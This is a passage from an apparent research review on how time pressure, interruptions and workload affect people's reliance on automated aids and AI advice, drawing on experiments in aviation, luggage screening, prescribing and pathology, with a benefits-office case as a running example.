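Checking did not protect everyone. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that people made commission errors in three ways. Some skipped part of the evidence, some saw that the evidence contradicted the aid but discounted it, and some opened the right readings without taking in what they showed. An office that records whether the officer opened the bank letter would catch only the first kind of error. The same experiment showed that a single failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct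 diagnoses did.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether the side tasks caused the errors, because every participant had side tasks. To find out, an experimenter would need to remove them for some participants, as Parasuraman and colleagues did with the joystick and fuel tasks. The recent experiments with AI advice by Swaroop, Rosbach, Chen and their colleagues don't answer the question either, because their participants worked on one task at a time.

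An older result also suggests that time pressure does not always reduce checking. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that left the repair to the operator with one that made the repair itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Operators with the second aid spent longer checking the diagnosis despite the deadline, possibly because they no longer had to carry out the repair and could use that time to check. Manzey and colleagues caution that strong practice effects and the difference in time pressure between the two conditions make the result hard to interpret.

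### From gauges to files

An officer doing casework would probably be better at monitoring than the cockpit experiments suggest. In the experiments, a displaced pointer was off to one side of the main work and vanished after ten seconds, whereas the bank letter stays in the file. If the telephone rings while the officer is on page 12, she can return to that page afterwards, though she loses some time and perhaps her train of thought.

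Participants in the cockpit also had no output to approve. The software dealt with the gauges whether or not anyone was watching, and the researchers had told people to focus on the other two tasks, so some of the shift in attention was what they had been asked to do. The officer has to open and sign each draft, which ensures that she attends to the case at some point but not that she looks beyond the draft. In the life-support experiments, people often accepted a diagnosis without looking beyond it.

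The cockpit is a better model for omission errors, such as the overlooked disability supplement. In the cockpit, the green light stayed on when the software missed a fault. Similarly, nothing alerts the officer to an omission, while she cannot help noticing her eighty other files and a ringing telephone.

Her software may also resemble the constant condition more than the varying one. A program that makes the same few kinds of mistake at a steady rate gives her little reason to revise the view of it she formed in her first week. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) likens reviewing AI recommendations to supervising automation, and reports an experiment in which people became more overreliant the longer they used such recommendations. The change took about 20 minutes in the cockpit, but in this experiment it also occurred when people used the system in short sessions spread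 over a longer period.

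## Baggage screening and target detection against the clock

People in the cockpit simulations missed faults because they had several things to do at once. In another group of experiments, people had a single task, searching an image for a target, but very little time to do it. An automated aid indicated whether it had detected a target, and the person gave the final answer.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets from a simulated unmanned aircraft with the help of an automated aid. People who were short of time were more likely to follow the aid's recommendations than people who had longer to evaluate them. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

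*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises a related experiment by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people tended to comply with the aid and did as well as it would have, or better.

Whether haste helps or hurts can depend on the aid, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a person copies the aid's answer on some images without really looking and uses only her own judgement on the rest.

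| | Her own accuracy | Share of images on which she copies the aid | Result with a 95% reliable aid | Result with a 60% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time | 85% | 30% | 88% | 77.5% |
| Hurried | 70% | 90% | 92.5% | 61% |

Her own judgement gets worse when she hurries, whichever aid she has. With the better aid, she gains more from copying than she loses from looking less carefully. Copying at random could never take her above the aid's 95%, so if people really did better than the aid, they must have overruled some of its wrong answers and accepted nearly all of the right ones. That is hard with a good aid, because someone who overrules 12 of its answers in 100, including all 5 wrong ones, still gets 93 right instead of 95.

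Rice and colleagues suggested, based on Rice and Keller's results, that time pressure might overcome people's reluctance to depend on highly reliable automation. But somebody has to know that the automation is reliable. A benefits office, for example, learns how often its drafts are wrong largely from the officers who check them, and officers on a tight deadline would provide less of this information.

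### How far the benefit extends

Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the targets were to find, and found that complying with the aid under time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. This may be because people can spot easy targets even in a hurry, so the aid adds little. In casework, a savings account that the claimant closed in March is an easier target if the bank letter is on page 2 of the file than if it is on page 31.

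*Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) tested whether people keep complying with an aid after time pressure ends. Seventy-two students completed two sessions with a 95% reliable aid, and the researchers hurried them in both sessions, one, or neither. Students who were hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were hurried again. They kept complying even when they had enough time to overrule the aid.

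With a 95% reliable aid, this was a good habit to keep. But an officer who starts signing drafts quickly during a backlog may carry on after the backlog has gone. If the drafts have since become less accurate, for example because the rules on savings have changed, the same habit will cost claimants money. The experiment did not include such a drop in accuracy.

### Judging worse and leaning towards "yes"

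*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no sign that hurried people relied more on an aid. The 45 participants, all novices, looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Some had five seconds per image and others ten. Each participant judged 240 images, half of them with an aid that was right 85% of the time. The whole image appeared for only a fifth of a second. Participants then had to move a small window over it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they had looked at.

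Accuracy averaged 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. A fall in accuracy can mean that people have become worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. It can also mean that they tell them apart as well as before but have become too ready, or not ready enough, to report a weapon. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, separates the two. Sensitivity measures how well someone distinguishes the two kinds of bag, and the response criterion measures which way they lean when they are unsure. Both come from the hit rate (the share of dangerous bags that a person reports) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless bags that she reports):

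sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means the person is guessing. A negative criterion means the person leans towards "yes, there is a weapon", and a positive one means they lean towards "no".

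The first four rows of the table are invented. The last row shows the aid that Rieger and colleagues used, with its errors scaled up. In every 60 images, that aid missed 1 of the 30 weapons and raised an alarm over 8 of the 30 harmless bags.

| Screener | Hits in 100 dangerous bags | False alarms in 100 harmless bags | Correct overall | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
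| Judges worse | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Leans towards "no" | 69 | 7 | 81% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Leans towards "yes" | 93 | 31 | 81% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| The aid | 97 | 27 | 85% | 2.5 | −0.6 |

The screener who judges worse and the one who leans towards "no" both miss 31 weapons in 100, so an airport that counted only missed weapons could not tell them apart. The first needs to see more in each image. The second already sees enough and could catch more weapons by stopping more bags, but this would also cause more false alarms.

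The hurried participants were worse at detecting weapons and less inclined to report one. Their sensitivity was 1.96, compared with 2.81 for the unhurried group, on a variant of the formula that gives 2.59 for the aid. Their criterion was −0.05, compared with −0.24. Their miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher and their false alarm rate 4.0 points higher. The shift towards "no" may partly reflect the experiment's rules, because Rieger and colleagues had told participants that running out of time would count as "no weapon".

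Most of the aid's mistakes were false alarms, and people were more inclined to report a target when they used it. Their criterion averaged −0.10 without the aid and −0.20 with it. Their accuracy fell from 88.3% alone to 86.3% with the aid, a small but statistically significant loss.

Time pressure hurt performance as much with the aid as without it. Rieger and colleagues give several reasons why their result may differ from earlier ones. The earlier studies imposed a much tighter time limit, which may have left people with little choice but to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and the aid was not very accurate by comparison. Copying all its answers would have made people 85% accurate, about five points worse than the unhurried group and only one point better than the hurried group. Participants who noticed this had no reason to rely on the aid more under time pressure.

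### Stopping the search early

A person who finds a gun in a bag can stop looking, but if the bag is harmless, she has to decide when she has looked enough. Rieger and colleagues found that correct answers took an average of 2.8 seconds when there was a weapon and 5.3 seconds when there was not. A time limit should therefore mainly cut short the searches that would end with the answer "no".

The mouse movements fit this. People with five seconds moved the window faster than people with ten, but they still uncovered less of the image on harmless bags. On dangerous bags they uncovered about the same amount. The aid also led people to stop searching sooner on harmless bags.

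An officer who checks a draft for errors is doing a similar search. Approving the draft is the "no" answer, which she gives when she stops looking without having found an error. If she stops at page 30, she will miss an error on page 31. On this reasoning, a quota would lead her to approve more faulty drafts even if her opinion of the software didn't change.

Time pressure also made people rely more on where weapons had usually been. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People with ten seconds were equally accurate wherever the weapon was, but with five seconds they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when it was in the usual quarter. Checking the usual place first is a sensible way to use limited time, but it makes unusual errors easier to miss. An officer who knows that the drafts often contain mistakes about savings may still catch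 those in six minutes but miss an unusual one about rent.

An aid can direct the search instead of proposing an answer. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, compared the two kinds of aid in a search for knives in luggage images shown for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. One aid marked the part of the image where a knife might be, and the other recommended stopping the bag or letting it pass. When the aids were 90% reliable, both improved sensitivity, and the marking aid improved it more. Aids that were 60% reliable gave no benefit.

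Liechty also plotted performance against viewing time. Such a curve rises steeply at first and then levels off. The aid that marked a place raised that final level, but people did not reach it any faster. Perhaps the mark let them use the time they had to check the aid's suggestion within a small area. For the officer, the equivalent would be software that highlights the bank letter rather than drafting a refusal.

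Highlighting can make people miss something important elsewhere. Cabin-baggage screeners missed more knives when an explosives detector had marked a different part of the image. Similarly, an officer whose software highlights the bank letter might overlook a medical report that entitles the claimant to a disability supplement.

### When the advice arrives

Two researchers from the 2021 experiment also ran two luggage-screening experiments in which each person had 4.5 seconds for some images and 9 seconds for others. People worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, those with an aid saw its advice before inspecting the bag, and time pressure worsened performance with or without an aid. In the second, they inspected the bag first and saw the advice before giving their final answer, and time pressure worsened performance only for people working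 alone.

People may use advice as a backup when it comes after their own search. After searching for only 4.5 seconds, they know how unsure they are and can rely on the recommendation if they need to. When the advice comes first, they have to decide how hard to search before they know how difficult the bag is. This is only one possible interpretation, because the comparison is between two separate experiments.

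Neither experiment replicated the finding that time pressure can improve performance. At best, time pressure did not lower the performance of people with an aid. People using the aid also did worse than the aid alone in most conditions, so they were still overruling too many right answers or accepting too many wrong ones.

Advice seems to offer some protection against time pressure even when people see it before they finish searching. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched for letters hidden in a simulated medical image. Time pressure lowered the sensitivity of those working alone but not of those with a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image when they were under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. The aid could hardly have shortened their search unless they saw its advice before they had finished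 looking.

Rieger and Manzey take the shorter searches as a sign that people were following the aid without checking it thoroughly. In two experiments, one changing the time limit from image to image and the other from block to block, human and aid together were always less sensitive than the aid alone. A manager who looked only at the results would see no harm from the deadline, even though people were examining less of each image. The reduced checking would show in the results only if the aid got worse.

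### Two seconds to compare two faces

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* by Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), 129 people in the United States decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. People answered, saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system, and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

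The system helped everyone, especially when viewing time was shortest. With two seconds to look, accuracy rose from about 63% before the advice to 78% after it. With ten seconds, it rose from about 68% to 80%. The advice thus reduced the accuracy difference between the two viewing times by more than half. At every viewing time, people with the advice were still more than 12 percentage points less accurate than the system alone.

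People changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after two seconds and on 14.8% after ten. This supports the paper's title, but Hua and colleagues point out that people who make more mistakes also disagree more often with an accurate system, and so have more chances to switch. By a rough calculation from their averages, people disagreed with the system on 36% of pairs after two seconds and 32% after ten, and switched in about 50% and 46% of those disagreements. So only about half of the extra switching seems to reflect a greater readiness to follow the system, and the rest is what one would expect if people were wrong more often.

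People's confidence in their first answer made a much larger difference. When the system was right, they switched to its answer on 30% of the pairs where they had first been guessing, but on only 7% of those where they had been definite. When the system was wrong, the figures were almost the same, at 33% and 7%.

Hua and colleagues predicted that people in a hurry would accept more of the system's errors, but did not find a significant increase. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the system made errors on only two pairs at each viewing time. After people saw the system's advice, their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% of its initial level with two seconds' viewing, 45% with five and 31% with ten. A larger experiment might well show a clear effect of time pressure, or show that these differences were due to chance.

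An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern, but none of the effects was statistically significant. Hua and colleagues think people did too well on their own for the advice to make much difference. That agrees with what Tunstall and Rice found for targets that were easy to see.

People could look at the faces for only two seconds, though they had as much time as they liked to answer. They could not see the faces again once they knew that the system disagreed with them, so they had to choose between a fading memory and a system that was right 92.3% of the time. An officer who doubts a draft, by contrast, can go back to the file if she has any of her six minutes left.

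## Clinicians who are interrupted or given ten seconds

A colleague may interrupt the benefits officer just as she goes back to the file to check a doubtful draft. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested whether interruptions make people rely more on software. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, and in one case potentially lethal. Students could look up every medicine in a reference built into the software.

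For three of the patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For the rest, it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The students knew the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them.

In each set of three patients, one had a short file with three medicines and one had a long file with eight. The other had a short file, but a new task appeared while the student was reading the reference work. The student had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before going on.

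| File | Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | Missed it, wrong alerts | Dropped a safe medicine, no alerts | Dropped it, wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Short, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Long | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts sharply increased both omission errors (missing the dangerous medicine) and commission errors (dropping a safe one). This happened even though the students, unlike people in the cockpit simulations, had only one main task. Correct alerts helped a great deal, with fewer than one student in ten missing the dangerous medicine.

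Interruptions and long files did not make the wrong alerts more harmful. Wrong alerts raised the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine by 33 percentage points on short files, 25 points on interrupted files and 27 points on long files, compared with the same kind of file without alerts.

### Whether the load was too light

One possible explanation is that errors were already near a ceiling. About four in five students missed the dangerous medicine even without an interruption, and the rest may have been people who always look everything up. But a ceiling cannot explain the change in commission errors, which had more room to rise. They fell by almost ten points when students were interrupted, although that could be due to chance.

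The interruptions may also have been too easy to recover from. Lyell and colleagues point out that half-finished orders stayed on the screen and that students had plenty of time to remember what they were doing. The officer is in a similar position if the telephone rings while the file is open, but she will find it harder to resume if she has to close the file to take the call.

Students were interrupted only after they had opened the reference work. Lyell and colleagues left out of the comparison the cases in which a student never opened it, including 36 of the 120 files in the condition with interruptions but no alerts. The experiment therefore tested whether an interruption spoils a check that someone has already begun, but it could not show whether people who expect constant interruptions stop checking.

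The experiment would probably have missed a small effect of interruptions, such as a five-point rise in errors. Lyell and colleagues chose the number of students to detect a difference of at least 25 points between wrong alerts and no alerts.

Long files were more demanding than short ones, according to an analysis of the students' cognitive load that the same team published in 2018. But students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced a lower load than those who caught it, the opposite of what one would expect if overload caused the errors. A likely reason is that relying on alerts is less work than checking, so a low reported load can be a result of reliance. Similarly, an officer who signs drafts unread may feel fresher at the end of the day than a colleague who reads every file.

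Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the software's logs to see how much the students had checked. Those who opened the reference work spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were correct. Students who did not open the page on the relevant medicine generally made more errors, but 46% of students who read the page that contradicted a false alarm still dropped the safe medicine.

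Students did spend less time checking each medicine in long files. They spent 34% of their time reading the reference work on short files and 20% on long ones. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a short file and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a long one, so they spent roughly 55 seconds reading about the three medicines in a short file and 63 seconds reading about the eight in a long one, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. They were still about as likely to open the page on the dangerous medicine, which may be why their errors did not increase. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest another reason, that even the short files may have been complex enough to produce automation bias.

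The students had no deadline, so these results concern cognitive load, not time pressure. They had little experience of prescribing, and more experienced people may resist wrong advice better, though not completely. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

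### Reminders in a busy clinic

Doctors at work often dismiss most of the alerts they see, unlike the students, more than half of whom acted on false alarms. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The software showed them reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

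Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and found that the share of reminders they accepted was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of her reminders when she gets three per visit would accept 14% if she got four and about 10% if she got five. The number she acts on per visit would fall from 0.6 to 0.56 and then 0.49, so patients would get slightly less of the recommended care. This assumes that the extra reminders caused the drop, but clinicians with many reminders may also have had sicker patients or differed in other ways that the statistical adjustments did not capture.

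About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed its repeats 88% of the time.

The number of patients or appointments clinicians had each year did not detectably affect the share of reminders they accepted. This doesn't show that case volume is harmless, because annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed someone is, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure, interruptions or multitasking. A doctor who works two very full days a week can see fewer patients in a year than a colleague who works five relaxed ones. Likewise, an office could not tell from the officer's yearly total of decisions how long she had for each file.

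Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people stop noticing an alert as they get used to it. If so, acceptance should be highest when a reminder is new and then decline. Only one of six new reminders followed this pattern. It was about flu vaccination for older patients, and acceptance probably fell because many of them had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Another team had found a steady decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial. Perhaps the New York clinicians were already dismissing so many reminders that they gave new ones little attention from the start.

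### Why overload can lead to dismissal

Clinicians who received more reminders accepted fewer of them, so overload does not always make people accept more suggestions. They probably accepted fewer because dismissing a reminder is less work than acting on it. A doctor can close a reminder about a diabetes test with one click, but accepting it may mean ordering the test and explaining it to the patient.

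For the benefits officer, accepting the suggestion is usually easier than rejecting it. She can sign a draft refusal with a click, but to reject it she has to read the file and write a new decision. If people with too much to do choose whatever takes least effort, they will dismiss alerts and sign drafts. Both may come from the same lack of checking, even though dismissing alerts looks like too little reliance and signing drafts looks like too much. Choosing the easier option would also help explain the students' behaviour, since they could satisfy an alert by removing the medicine but had to give a reason to override it.

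For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many said they recognised an alert by its title, colour or layout and closed it without reading the rest. One compared this to a game of "whack-a-mole". Their reasons included time pressure, too much information and alerts that appeared at the wrong moment. One doctor objected to a prompt about resuscitation plans that appeared whenever they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

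Some of these doctors began to read alerts again after making a mistake, but went back to closing them unread when nothing further went wrong. Others said they did not feel tired of alerts at all, because they could close them so quickly. The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, or how often the doctors closed an alert that mattered.

Dismissal can also be a reasonable response to bad alerts. Ancker and colleagues mention that people may adjust how often they respond according to how often it proves worthwhile. If 95 of every 100 drug warnings are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses 95% of them may be choosing well, if she accepts the right five. Nobody reviewed the 1.5 million alerts in the New York records to see which ones deserved attention, so we cannot tell whether busy clinicians made worse choices or only fewer changes. At another hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of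 alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards.

An officer whose software marks 60 of her 80 files with "possible undeclared income" will probably learn to dismiss the message. She will then make fewer commission errors, because she no longer acts on false alarms, but she will also ignore the message in the few files where it is right. These misses are not omission errors as defined here, because the software did point out the problem, and an overreliance rate would not count them.

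Wider research on clinicians and AI has found both responses. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described overreliance or related biases, while others found that clinicians distrusted the AI or dismissed its alerts. A finding about one kind of suggestion may therefore not hold for another. The New York records are more relevant to an officer who receives risk flags than to one who receives finished drafts.

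### Ten seconds for a tissue slide

A suggested number, which an expert can adopt, ignore or adjust, falls somewhere between an alert and a draft. Rosbach and colleagues tested such suggestions with pathology staff, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the rest.

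In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a study of confirmation bias by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2025), participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers calculated that entering an estimate would take at least seven seconds, but people in a trial run found this too short. The researchers then chose ten seconds, the average time of the fastest person in the trial. The software blurred the image and the AI's output after three quarters of the time had passed. Participants could still submit an answer late, but only from memory. A number is probably easier to remember than the details of a tissue image, so the blurring itself may have favoured the AI.

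In the same report, Rosbach and colleagues put the average reliance on the AI at 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The formula was:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

Suppose a pathologist working alone estimates that 41% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, and the AI estimates 61%. If her final estimate is 51%, she is 10 points from her first answer and 10 from the AI's, so her reliance is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. On this slide, a reliance of 0.49 would give a final estimate of 50.8%, and 0.55 would give 52%. The countdown therefore moved final estimates toward the AI's by a little over one point for every 20 points of disagreement, a statistically significant but small increase in reliance.

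Some of the measured reliance may be ordinary inconsistency. Because the formula ignores direction, it gives a positive score to any change, even one unrelated to the AI. If the pathologist ignored the AI but her estimates varied by 10 points between sittings, she would score 0.5 for a second estimate of 51% and 0.25 for one of 31%. If they varied by only 5 points, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.17. Hurried people are probably less consistent, which would raise their average score even if the AI had no more influence on them.

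In their later analysis, Rosbach and colleagues used a method that takes direction into account. It treats the final estimate as a mixture of the first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate ≈ constant + a × first estimate + b × AI estimate

With the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate (b) rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the person's own first estimate (a) fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This suggests that people relied more on the AI when they were rushed. But inconsistency could also affect this result. A first estimate made in ten seconds is a less exact record of a person's opinion, so it will predict her final answer less well, and some of the influence of her own opinion may be counted in the weight on the AI's estimate.

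More experienced people relied on the AI less. The reliance score was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, and the countdown raised it by about the same amount. The researchers assigned the countdown but not people's experience, so there is better evidence that the countdown affected reliance than that experience did.

### As many errors, but larger ones

Clinicians abandoned a right answer after wrong AI advice in 19 of 280 estimates without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it. In those cases, the average distance between the final estimate and the true value rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points with the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure had made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

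The two results can differ because frequency depended on a threshold. A direct DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and an estimate counted as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. Suppose a slide contains 30% tumour cells, and an AI estimate of 20% leads someone to lower hers from 28% to 24%. Her estimate now counts as wrong, although it is only 6 points off. On a slide with 80% tumour cells, a wrong AI estimate might lead someone else to lower hers from 75% to 50%. Her estimate is now 30 points off, but it does not count as an overturned answer because it is still above 25%.

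A benefits office could make the same mistake if it counted only wrong decisions. Rushed officers might sign as many faulty overpayment drafts as before but correct them less, so claimants would repay £280 too much on average instead of £190. The error rate would stay the same, but the harm to claimants would rise by almost half.

In the pathology experiment, though, the evidence for larger errors is weak. Each condition had only 19 cases, and the errors within each varied widely. If the cases are treated as independent, the reported spread gives an estimated margin of error of about 12 or 13 points either way around the 8.4-point difference. The countdown may have made these errors larger, or it may have had no effect on them. Rosbach and colleagues relied on descriptive statistics for this comparison because there were so few cases.

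The finding of equal frequency is also uncertain. Nineteen cases in 280 is 6.8%, and the data are compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction. A rise from 7% to 11% would matter a good deal in a laboratory that examines thousands of samples.

Overall, the AI brought people's estimates closer to the truth, and it may have helped more when they were rushed. With AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Time pressure increased the average error by 1.7 points when people worked alone but by only 0.5 points when they had the AI's help, though that difference was not statistically significant either. The AI did more harm than good when people agreed with it by moving their estimates across the 25% threshold, which is used to decide whether a sample is suitable for the test. They did this 67 times, and in 38 of those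 cases they had been on the correct side before.

### When the AI repeats a person's own mistake

Counting overturned answers misses cases where a person was wrong from the start and the AI agreed. Suppose the officer skims the file, decides that the claimant has too much in savings, and then opens a draft that gives the same reason. The draft has not changed her mind, but it may have stopped her from looking for the bank letter.

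Rosbach and colleagues looked for this effect in the same experiment. They selected cases in which the person's estimate was more than five points off both with and without AI. They then compared those in which the AI made a similar mistake in the same direction with those in which its estimate was more than 15 points from the person's own.

| | Cases | Weight on the AI's estimate | Weight on the person's first estimate | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
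|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI made a similar mistake | 78 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| AI differed by more than 15 points | 139 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

People gave the AI more weight when it agreed with their mistake, and they were more confident in the result. Rosbach and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that fits what you already believe. The added confidence is worrying because it gives people less reason to ask for a second opinion.

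The weights are harder to interpret, because when two estimates are only a few points apart, it is difficult to tell which one someone followed. The selection may also exaggerate the effect, since it left out everyone who saw the AI repeat her mistake and corrected it anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse. Earlier research partly supported this, as criminal investigators had relied more on their existing beliefs when time was short, although software testers had not. In the pathology experiment, the bias instead seemed weaker under time pressure. The researchers suggest that people in a hurry may accept the AI's answer whether or not it matches their own.

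More simply, the apparent fall in confirmation bias under time pressure may only be the rise in reliance measured in another way. Rosbach and colleagues measured how closely the distance between the final answer and the AI's depended on the distance between the first answer and the AI's. The coefficient was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. On the slide where the pathologist first said 41% and the AI said 61%, she would end up 13 points from the AI with the first coefficient and about 11 with the second, ignoring the small constant in the model. The same would happen if she gave every AI estimate somewhat more weight when rushed, whether it agreed with her or not. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed weight could produce such a relationship, and they added the comparison in the table for that reason, but they did not repeat it for the two time conditions.

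## AI recommendations shown before or after a person's own answer

The pathologists had recorded their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's. An office could similarly require the benefits officer to enter her own decision before the draft opens. Two experiments from 2023 and 2024 are relevant to whether this would protect her when she is short of time. Their results seem at first to conflict, because hurried people followed the AI more in one experiment and less in the other.

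### Prescribing by rule

In their 2024 experiments, Swaroop and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to treat as many imaginary aliens as they could. Each alien had its own symptoms and rules. In one puzzle, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. Each alien had two correct medicines, one of which treated more of the symptoms. The better one scored a full point, the other scored half a point, and any other medicine scored nothing.

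The AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, the second-best for 20% and a wrong one for 20%. Its average accuracy was 70% (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5), with second-best recommendations counted as half correct. The overreliance rate covered both the second-best and the wrong recommendations.

One group got advice before answering, a second got it after answering, a third got a random mix of advice before, advice after and no advice, and a fourth got none. People under time pressure saw a timer for the whole session as well as the 60-second timer for each puzzle. Those who got advice after answering had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider.

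In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with timers throughout or without any. The first figure in each cell is for people without timers, and the second is for people with timers.

| Group | Overreliance rate | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |
| Advice first | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
| Advice after | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |
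| Mixed | 50% → 44% | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 |

When people saw the AI's advice before giving their own answer, timers raised the overreliance rate by a statistically significant 18 percentage points. Yet their accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 points for people who received no advice.

These figures are compatible because copying a bad recommendation often loses few points. In 100 puzzles, the AI makes 40 bad recommendations. People without timers match about 16 of them and people with timers about 24, or roughly seven more. If half of the extra matches are second-best medicines, and the person would otherwise have found the best medicine every time, the loss is about five points in 100.

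The real loss was smaller, probably because hurried people, who scored only 51% on their own, would often have gone wrong without the AI too. Copying the AI also gave them the best medicine in the 60 puzzles where it recommended it. Compared with getting no advice, seeing the recommendation first raised scores by 11 points for people without timers and 23 points for people with them. The second figure is imprecise because each group without advice had only about 20 people.

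The timers also let people treat far more aliens. At the average speeds in the table, someone shown the advice first would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. Her score would rise from about 12 to about 22, but the points she lost would also roughly double, from about four to about eight. An office with a backlog might welcome the faster work, even though more people would get bad decisions.

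Some of the 18-point rise may be coincidental matches between people's own mistakes and the AI's. The advice-after group can be used as a rough check, because its members also hurried through their own answers and should have had more coincidental matches too. Their overreliance rate rose by eight points. The remaining ten points or so seem to come from seeing the advice first, but a rough calculation from the reported standard errors gives a margin of error of about 17 points either way. There is good evidence that the timers increased overreliance when advice came first, but much weaker evidence that their effect was smaller when it came after.

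People who matched many bad recommendations in the first ten minutes generally did so in the second ten as well. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group with timers, Swaroop and colleagues found that these people scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came before their own answer and 70% when it came after. Having to answer first slowed the others down and improved their accuracy little. If that holds up, an office would do better to hide the draft from some officers in difficult cases than to always hide it from everyone.

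### Habits that outlast the timer

Swaroop and colleagues found no clear effect of timers in their first experiment, in which 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. When people saw the AI's advice before giving their own answer, the overreliance rate was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people had no advice, their accuracy was 58% without timers and 59% with them.

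The likely reason is that people kept hurrying after the timers were removed. Those who started without timers worked faster in their second untimed shift than in their first, and in that second shift they behaved much as they did when timed.

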